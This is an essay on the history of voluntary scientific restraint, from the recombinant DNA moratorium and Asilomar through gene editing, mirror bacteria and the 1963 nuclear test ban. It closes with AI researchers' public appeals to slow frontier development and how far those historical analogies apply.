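In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. The halt was to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to contain them. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of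 Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging potential risks with little experimental evidence. Eleven people signed, including Cohen and Boyer, who were well placed to get ahead of other scientists in this research.

About 150 people, most of them American scientists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. Not everyone in the field thought caution was justified. At an earlier meeting there, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale had argued that the lives cancer research would save might justify even five or ten deaths.

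| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Joining DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
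| High | Making an organism that could do severe harm to people or the environment | Air locks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

A few experiments remained off limits, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or used toxin genes. For everything else, the scale shifted the argument from whether to allow the research to how much protection each experiment needed, which made compromise easier. The participants also wanted protection to be strictest at the start and to change as they learned more.

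The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. It kept four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and added three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use bacteria so weakened that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Members of Congress also proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH could control most university research without a law because it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold the money.

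### A city council's moratorium

Nobody at Asilomar had suggested that people living near a laboratory should have a say, but residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon demanded one. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its own biologists objected that it would be unsafe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years over parking and new buildings, read about the dispute in a newspaper and called public hearings. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific jargon.

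On 7 July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It later extended the moratorium by another three months. Meanwhile a review board of local people, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, studied the risks. The board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, such as health monitoring for laboratory workers. In February 1977 the council wrote these recommendations into law and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The law also banned P4 work in the city.

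Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that historians have underrated this local episode. The council acted under its ordinary power to protect public health, which applied to laboratories regardless of who funded them. Scientists had much less influence over a city than over an NIH committee. David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, complained to his university that Cambridge prohibited work the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. In the 1980s Arthur D. Little, the firm that had graded companies under the Sullivan Principles, sued over another Cambridge health rule, which covered toxic chemicals. The state's highest court sided with the city, which also strengthened the legal basis for local DNA rules.

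### Why the halt held

In 1974 the field was small enough for its top researchers to bring the key players together (Michigan Public, 2025). Several front-runners had also signed the letter, so anyone tempted to continue could see in print that the strongest competitors had agreed to stop. Such common knowledge makes restraint possible in a stag hunt. A scientist who continued anyway would also have had to ask the same few public agencies for the next grant.

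The demand was also modest, since a biologist could give up two types of experiment for a few months and still have plenty to do. The scientists had a personal reason to be careful, because they and their students would be the first to catch anything infectious they created. When Berg had his staff tested in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though nobody had become ill.

The National Library of Medicine says that all scientists observed the moratorium. That may be true, but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the claim rests mostly on the absence of known breaches. The halt was also short enough that few people had much to gain by cheating.

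Little money was at stake during the moratorium, but commercial interest was growing. In May 1974, two months before the letter appeared, *The New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day make insulin. A Stanford licensing officer read the article and persuaded Cohen to seek a patent. Stanford applied in November, during the moratorium. Some Stanford scientists worried about how it would look for the university to patent the technique while some of its professors were urging others to go slow, and Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after Asilomar. A voluntary halt would probably have gone less smoothly once the company had investors to satisfy.

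Frontier AI developers already have investors and customers, and no public agency could stop their work by refusing a grant. A public letter could still create common knowledge among them, but most of the other conditions that helped Berg would be missing.

### What happened when companies arrived

Commercial competition weakened compliance with the rules even in university laboratories. In early 1977 a UCSF team trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers discovered the mistake on 4 February but continued to work with the results for some time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Federal money paid for much of this research, so the NIH could threaten to withhold grants, but that threat does little unless someone checks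 what happens in the laboratory.

Private firms that took no federal money did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, although many submitted their plans voluntarily. Stanford said it would require firms to follow the guidelines as a condition of using its patent. Yi finds little evidence that this kept the technology under control.

Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the strictest level of containment, so Genentech's Boyer hired chemists to build an artificial version. The guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and the synthetic gene contained none, so Genentech avoided the hazard as well as the rule. By September 1978 its bacteria were making human insulin. Harvard's Walter Gilbert, who was in the same race and had helped found a rival company, Biogen, went to a British biological warfare laboratory at Porton Down to do experiments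 that Cambridge, Massachusetts, would have delayed.

Biogen nevertheless chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. Its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and a company executive said the battle over DNA had already taken place in Cambridge, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to needing a new permit every year. In 1981 the council agreed to an annual inspection instead and voted 8–1 to pass a law aimed mainly at private firms. Another start-up, the Genetics Institute, had tried to set up in nearby Somerville, which had no such rules, but gave up because residents were so hostile. By 2024, around ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

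The Boston firms accepted binding rules when they had a strong reason to be in a particular place and could predict what the rules would cost, which is evidence that companies don't always flee regulation. Californian firms had more places to choose from and tended to look for lenient towns. One of them, Cetus, stayed in Emeryville after the town adopted rules but hoped nobody would enforce them.

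The NIH began to relax its federal guidelines in late 1978, less than two and a half years after issuing them. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

Historians disagree about why the precautions were relaxed. The National Library of Medicine says that experience showed the dangers to be minimal. Scientists had also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene was less likely to work in *E. coli* than they had feared. Yi gives more weight to commercial pressure for deregulation. Both explanations are probably right. The scientists at Asilomar had said from the start that precautions should follow the evidence, so relaxing them was consistent with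 that principle. But the people who judged the evidence often wanted to do the experiments, and Roy Curtiss, a prominent scientist in the field, warned about this appearance of self-interest in 1976.

Some scientists later thought they had been too cautious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that James Watson, who had signed the letter, regretted supporting the moratorium and campaigned against legislation. He had a point about the size of the risk, but he was judging the decision with knowledge that nobody had in 1974. A seven-month delay was a minor setback if the alternative was a small chance of spreading a cancer-causing gene in a common gut bacterium.

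### The subjects and people left out

Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the new technique. He thought ethics and politics would obscure the technical discussion of hazards. Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who had taught Mertz, wanted to talk about eugenics and who controlled the research. The organisers considered inviting him but left him out. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that the public needed to be involved in such decisions.

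The historian Susan Wright says these exclusions were deliberate. In comments published by Biosafety Now, she calls Asilomar an "inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. Benjamin Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation of this kind can protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually causes distrust.

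The meeting's omission of weapons looks especially bad in hindsight. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly building a large weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. However, discussing weapons at the meeting probably would not have stopped a government that was prepared to break a treaty.

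Defenders of Asilomar can reply that its narrow agenda made agreement possible. This is plausible, because the participants had three and a half days and struggled to agree even on laboratory precautions. If they had also had to agree on eugenics and weapons, they would probably have produced no rules at all.

But this reply justifies only Asilomar's narrow agenda, and the critics also object to its narrow choice of participants. The Cambridge review board also kept to a narrow question, but most of its members were not scientists. They called the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge" and considered only public health. Within months they had produced rules that scientists could live with, and the board wrote in its report that it had never worried about universities losing money or researchers. Asilomar's organizers could have kept their agenda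 and still invited more people who had nothing to gain from the research.

### Gene-edited babies

In December 2015 Baltimore returned to the question he had postponed, when he chaired an international summit on human gene editing. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to create a child from an edited embryo until there was good evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. The child could pass such edits on to later generations. But in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited in an attempt to make the children resistant to HIV.

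Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui but could not punish him. The Chinese government charged him with illegal medical practices, and he served three years in prison, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* notes. The 2015 declaration had failed in a way the 1974 letter had not. Many more people had the skill to edit an embryo than had been able to join DNA in 1974, and he could work largely in secret.

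In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, then 92, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on implanting edited embryos. They wanted governments to promise not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, discussed its plans with others and established broad support at home. Laboratory research could continue, as could gene therapy whose changes patients do not pass on to their children. Governments did not adopt the moratorium, though many already had laws against creating children from edited embryos.

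Investors have since become interested in embryo editing. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, was raising money in 2025, and Manhattan Genomics of New York announced a team of scientific advisers that October. Both had closed by April 2026. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that they closed over money and internal conflict, so the closures can't be credited to scientific disapproval. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reports that two other American companies, Preventive and Origin Genomics, were still pursuing embryo editing in May.

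Preventive has raised about $30 million. The *Wall Street Journal* identified Sam Altman of OpenAI as an early investor, Particle.news reports. American law prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and the company says it is doing only preliminary research. But other reporting, summarised in Particle.news' *Altman, Mulherin and Armstrong Back $30 Million Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*, says the company has looked at countries where the procedure is legal, possibly including the United Arab Emirates, and has found an interested couple. Preventive denies having found a couple. National laws have so far done more than the scientists' appeal to limit such companies to laboratory research, but a company may be able to avoid those laws by moving abroad.

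### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 an international group of scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists feared that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants without much resistance, and that natural predators might not control them either.

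The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the group had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Like Berg, they gave up their own work, which makes them more credible than outsiders with nothing to lose. The group does not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria. Their request was also narrow, since chemists can keep studying individual mirror molecules, some of which may make long-lasting drugs.

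Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, now refuse to support work aimed at creating mirror life, though the US National Science Foundation awarded two related grants worth nearly $4 million in 2019. More than 150 experts discussed the danger at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and the US National Academies held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, wants laws that ban mirror organisms outright.

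The argument for a law is that the voluntary halt has been easy so far and may not stay easy. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium today, and no company depends on one. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life is growing, BBC Science Focus reports. Laboratories have already made several of the basic parts, including mirror enzymes, and drug research gives companies a good reason to make more. Each new part can be worthwhile and still leave less work for someone who wants to build the whole organism. A refusal by American foundations to fund that work would not stop a laboratory with private money or government backing.

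## The campaign against nuclear weapon tests

Berg and his fellow biologists could stop their experiments because they ran their own laboratories. The physicists who built the atomic bomb worked for the US Army, and when some of them asked for restraint in 1945, the army dismissed their request. A decade later, a larger and more varied group of campaigners made the narrower demand that nuclear test explosions end. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground.

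### Two appeals from inside the bomb programme

Many scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, had worked on the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945. On 11 June a committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, secretly advised the government on what to do next.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an arms agreement. Without an agreement, they expected a race to begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and they thought other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested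 its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Franck and his colleagues also argued that if a race was inevitable, the United States should keep the bomb secret to lengthen its lead, because revealing it would only start the race sooner.

Four physicists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected the proposal. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they concluded that no technical demonstration would convince Japan to surrender. Officials who wanted to use the bomb could therefore cite scientists at least as distinguished as Franck.

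Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, tried next. In 1939 he had written the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to begin work on the bomb. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which sixty-nine colleagues also signed, asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) reports that Edward Teller meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it. It also reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held on to the petition until August, when an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and that Truman never saw it.

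Groves also had the Chicago scientists polled, then put the results away with the petition. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* reports that only 15 per cent wanted the bomb used in the most effective military way, while 46 per cent preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender.

Physicists respected Szilard, but secrecy law barred him from taking his case to the public or Congress, and he could reach the president only through a general who despised him. Refusing to work would have achieved little by then, because the army had tested a bomb the day before the petition's date. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project, and the work continued without him.

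### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, governments discussed international control of atomic energy. In March 1946, American officials and advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere. No country would be allowed its own uranium plant, so inspectors would not have to judge whether such a plant was peaceful.

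Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations that June. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his main change was to add penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons first and work out controls afterwards. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls worked, while Gromyko wanted it to give them up before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan 10–0 on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could not take effect.

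Franck and his colleagues had written that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement. In terms of the two-company game, they thought the powers were in a stag hunt. The Soviet evidence is less encouraging. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it quotes Gromyko's later judgement that Stalin would never have given it up. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either, which is also what a distrustful player in a stag hunt would think. Since the United States never offered to disarm early, it is not certain that Stalin would have refused a fairer plan, though it seems likely.

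### Fallout and the first appeals

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on the people of Rongelap and Utirik atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. More than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons over the next year or so.

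In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed days before his death. Its eleven signatories, who included both communists and anti-communists, urged governments to recognise that nuclear war could end the human race and to settle their disputes peacefully. This appeal was so general that hardly any government could have told whether it had complied. The manifesto's practical result was a series of meetings between Soviet and Western scientists, which Rotblat organised. The meetings were named after the Canadian village of Pugwash, where the first took place in July 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested using sealed automatic instruments to detect underground tests, so that fewer foreign inspectors would have to visit.

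Other campaigners concentrated on the tests. In April 1957 Radio Oslo broadcast an appeal by Albert Schweitzer, a theologian who ran a hospital in Gabon and had won the Nobel Peace Prize. He urged the public to demand an end to testing. Willard Libby of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and tested the bombs, replied in an open letter that the risk from fallout was very small compared with risks people accepted every day. In May the chemist Linus Pauling began a petition against the tests, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries.

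Libby and Pauling could both have been right. If fallout gave each person a one in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, an individual might reasonably ignore the risk, but it would mean 30,000 deaths among the roughly 3 billion people then alive. Doctors could not have told those cancers apart from the millions of others, so the victims would not have known to complain to their senators.

### The teeth of St. Louis

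Strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, behaves much like calcium in the body. It falls with rain on pasture, passes into cows' milk and lodges in children's bones and teeth. The AEC had been studying this in secret. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) reports that the AEC collected more than 1,500 human samples, many of them from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented.

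In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar pointed out that the baby teeth children shed were usable samples and free. A new group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, took up his idea that December. Its founders included the biologist Barry Commoner, who had helped Pauling draft his petition. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the founders also included 36 doctors, nine Christian ministers and three rabbis, and more than half of the 185 charter members were women. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the tooth survey, and women volunteers did most of the collecting and cataloguing.

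The volunteers gave out forms through schools, libraries and drugstores and advertised on children's television. Parents reported when and where the child was born and how the child had been fed as a baby. Each donor got a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey* records that 10,000 teeth arrived in one month of 1960, and that the US Public Health Service paid $197,454 for a laboratory to measure pollution from the government's own weapon tests.

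The laboratory sorted the teeth by the child's birth date, birthplace and feeding, and also by type, because molars and incisors form at different ages and absorb different amounts. Technicians ground up each batch and measured its strontium-90 in picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. The first large report, *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, appeared in *Science* in 1961 and drew on 20,439 teeth. In incisors from bottle-fed children, the level roughly tripled, from 0.188 picocuries for those born in late 1951 to 0.588 for those born in late 1954. A 1963 paper found a sevenfold increase between 1951 and 1957.

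Popular accounts often give a much larger figure. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) puts the level in children born in 1963 at fifty times that in children born in 1950. The laboratory's data support a rise of about that size. *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* (Rosenthal) gives a peak of 10.6 picocuries in incisors from late 1963 and early 1964. But children lose their first incisors at about six or seven, so those teeth fell out around 1970 and cannot have influenced anyone who voted on the treaty in 1963.

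The survey also measured exposure, not illness. Rosenthal, who ran the laboratory tests, wrote years after the treaty that nobody knew what biological effects such levels would have. Estimates of the deaths caused by nuclear testing still vary widely. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated 15,000 cancer deaths among Americans alive between 1951 and 2000, while the economist Keith Meyers calculated 395,000 to 695,000 excess American deaths between 1951 and 1973.

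The tooth findings could persuade parents even without a demonstrated link to illness. They could reach a mother who would have skipped an article about global cancer rates, because she had sent in her own child's tooth and the laboratory had found strontium-90 from bomb tests in teeth like it. Rosenthal later showed that the concentration of strontium-90 in a bottle-fed child's incisors was about 0.63 times that in local milk, so published milk readings could be used to estimate the level in a particular town's children. President Kennedy reasoned in the same way when he defended the treaty on television in July 1963. He spoke of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth*, 2022) and denied that their fate was a statistical issue.

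### The campaigners and what they suffered

Two American organisations campaigned on this concern. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, began in 1957 under Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker. It bought full-page newspaper advertisements, including one in 1962 that showed Benjamin Spock, a widely trusted paediatrician, looking anxiously at a small girl. Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day protest on 1 November 1961, when its organisers estimated that 50,000 women in sixty cities left their homes and jobs to take part. They protested as mothers and talked about contaminated milk, which made it awkward for politicians to call them dupes of Moscow.

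Some politicians tried to link the campaign to communism. In December 1962 the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned members of Women Strike for Peace. The women brought babies to the hearing and applauded their witnesses, and newspapers made fun of the congressmen. SANE fared worse after Senator Thomas Dodd alleged in 1960 that communists had infiltrated it. Cousins cooperated and the organisation barred communists, which drove away many supporters, including Pauling.

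Pauling suffered more for his activism than most campaigners. The State Department refused him a passport in 1952 and did not fully relent until he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry two years later. In 1958 he gave up the chairmanship of chemistry at the California Institute of Technology under pressure over his politics. In 1960 Dodd's subcommittee demanded the names of people who had collected signatures for his petition. He refused, at the risk of prison, and the senators eventually backed down. On 10 October 1963, the day the treaty took effect, the Nobel committee announced that he had won the peace prize. *Life* magazine called the award "a weird insult", and he left the institute soon afterwards. In Britain, Russell spent a week in prison in 1961, aged 89, for helping to plan a sit-down protest.

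Less famous scientists had less protection. Few signatories of Szilard's petition went on working in the weapons industry after the war. Some failed to get security clearance, and others did not want to continue. Government lists from about 1945 and 1946 sort the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date their jobs ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

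### A treaty that needed no inspectors

The three nuclear powers had already tried to stop testing without a treaty. From November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal halt without inspections. The halt began a month before the tooth survey, which the Missouri Encyclopedia describes as a probable contributor to it. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a long series of explosions that it had prepared during talks on a permanent ban. Other governments could detect an explosion but not the preparations for one, so the Soviet Union gained a lead of several months.

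The Arms Control Association's tally shows how fast testing recovered:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain, France and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 3 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 | 6 |

Negotiators could not agree on a complete ban because underground tests were hard to identify from abroad. An explosion in the air scatters debris that other countries can collect with aircraft, and an explosion in the sea makes a sound that carries for thousands of miles. But a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American officials therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, while Khrushchev, who regarded inspection as spying, offered three.

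Cousins carried messages between Moscow, Washington and the Vatican, visiting Khrushchev in December 1962 and April 1963. On 11 April 1963 Pope John XXIII, who was dying of cancer, published *Pacem in Terris* ("Peace on Earth"), and Cousins gave Khrushchev a copy. John asked for an end to the arms race, equal and simultaneous cuts in stockpiles, and a ban on nuclear weapons with effective controls. He addressed all people of good will, not only Catholics, and he had no stake in either side's weapons. He also asked for more than either government would give. If he had an effect, it was probably to make it respectable for Western Catholics to support talks with communists.

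In June Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and in July Khrushchev accepted a partial ban. Negotiators finished the text in less than two weeks. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any underground explosion whose debris crosses a border. It needed no inspectors because each government could detect the others' tests from outside their borders. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

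Kennedy had promised an active programme of underground tests to win over his military chiefs, and he and his successors kept the promise. About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after 1963. The world's stockpile of warheads rose from a little over 30,000 that year to well over 60,000 in the mid-1980s. France and China refused to sign the treaty and together carried out more than sixty further atmospheric tests, the last by China in 1980.

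The treaty did work as a public health measure, though. None of its three original parties has tested above ground since. The average level of strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell from 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 in 1967.

A later treaty, signed in 1996, would also ban underground tests, but it has never entered into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump ordered American testing to resume, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

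### Who deserves the credit

In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the protest movement forced governments towards the treaty. His best evidence includes the accounts of two Kennedy advisers, who had no obvious reason to flatter protesters at the expense of the government they had served. Jerome Wiesner, the science adviser, gave Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling the main credit for moving the president. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, traced the treaty to worldwide concern about fallout.

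The main difficulty for this view is timing. Protest was already strong in 1958, yet more tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. The United States and Britain proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in September 1961 and a broader partial ban in August 1962, and Khrushchev turned both down. He accepted a partial ban in July 1963. In between, the Cuban missile crisis had brought him and Kennedy close to nuclear war, and his quarrel with China had become an open break. These events explain his change of position better than the protests of American mothers, whose influence in Moscow had not suddenly grown.

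Both leaders also had strategic reasons to sign. Their countries had just finished large series of tests and could continue underground, whereas a country new to testing would find it harder to start underground. Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that he told his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would help prevent one or tolerate American action against it. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement that kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands.

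The treaty's terms do not settle the argument. Concern about fallout would be enough to explain why it banned tests in the air but not underground, and so would the wish to detect cheating without inspectors.

The movement's influence is clearest in the Senate. Eric Reiss, Louise's husband and also a physician, had told senators about the build-up of fallout in people. Commoner claimed that letters from parents who could spell "strontium 90" had won over a chamber full of cold warriors. But he was not neutral, and in August 1963 Kennedy complained that letters to Congress ran about fifteen to one against the treaty. Cousins then helped organise a national campaign with White House support, and by September polls showed around 80 per cent of Americans in favour.

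Kennedy already wanted a test ban, as PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* acknowledges, so The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) overstates the case when it claims that the study of baby teeth persuaded him to sign. Most plausibly, the campaigners made testing the subject on which both leaders wanted a success and made a treaty politically safe to vote for, while Cuba and China explain why Khrushchev agreed when he did. Without the campaign, the missile crisis might have produced little more than the "hotline", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed on that June.

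### How far the comparison with AI goes

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so and found the history more useful as a source of concepts, warnings and bold ideas than as a model to copy. One warning, from the Baruch Plan, is that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it would lock in one country's lead, however sincere its sponsors are.

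Hatz also lists differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. Software is much harder to track than uranium. After Hiroshima, it was clear what an atomic bomb could do, while experts still disagree about the worst risks of AI. Some of the works she reviews argue that inspectors could track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, which matters for any agreement between the United States and China.

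The test ban itself depended on two further conditions. First, every atmospheric test spread fallout over other countries, so a rival's scientists or a committee in St. Louis could collect evidence without permission. Training an AI model leaves no such evidence in other countries. Second, the armed forces could continue testing underground. The closest AI equivalent to this partial ban would be a rule against releasing dangerous models to the public that left companies free to train and use them internally. Companies might well accept such a rule, and it could prevent real harm, but they would continue the race out of public view.

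Most leaders of the campaign feared nuclear war more than fallout. They focused on fallout because people could measure it and picture it in their own children. When the tests went underground, many supporters thought the danger had passed, and the American movement shrank within a few years while the arsenals kept growing.

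## AI researchers and employees who ask for a slower pace

In 1945 Leo Szilard had to send his petition through a general who despised him. AI researchers work for private companies and can publish their appeals online, as they have done several times since 2023. Their requests have become milder since then, and more of the people making them work for frontier developers.

### Three warnings in 2023

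In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible.

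No major developer observed the pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk signed the letter in the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, so a developer willing to stop if the others did could not tell from the list what they intended.

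Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, did not sign either. He worked at Google and did not want to criticise AI companies while he was there. In May 2023 he announced that he had left and could now talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google.

Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. The statement made the concern respectable, but it contained no specific demands, so a company head could sign it and still start training a larger model.

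### The request in "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating this research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

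The signatories argued that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they did not ask any company to slow down. They also argued that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. If those means take years to build, anyone who expects to need them in 2028 should want work to begin now. In a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, calls for what he thinks is missing: a draft treaty, serious talks with China, and technology for checking that neither country is secretly training models above an agreed size.

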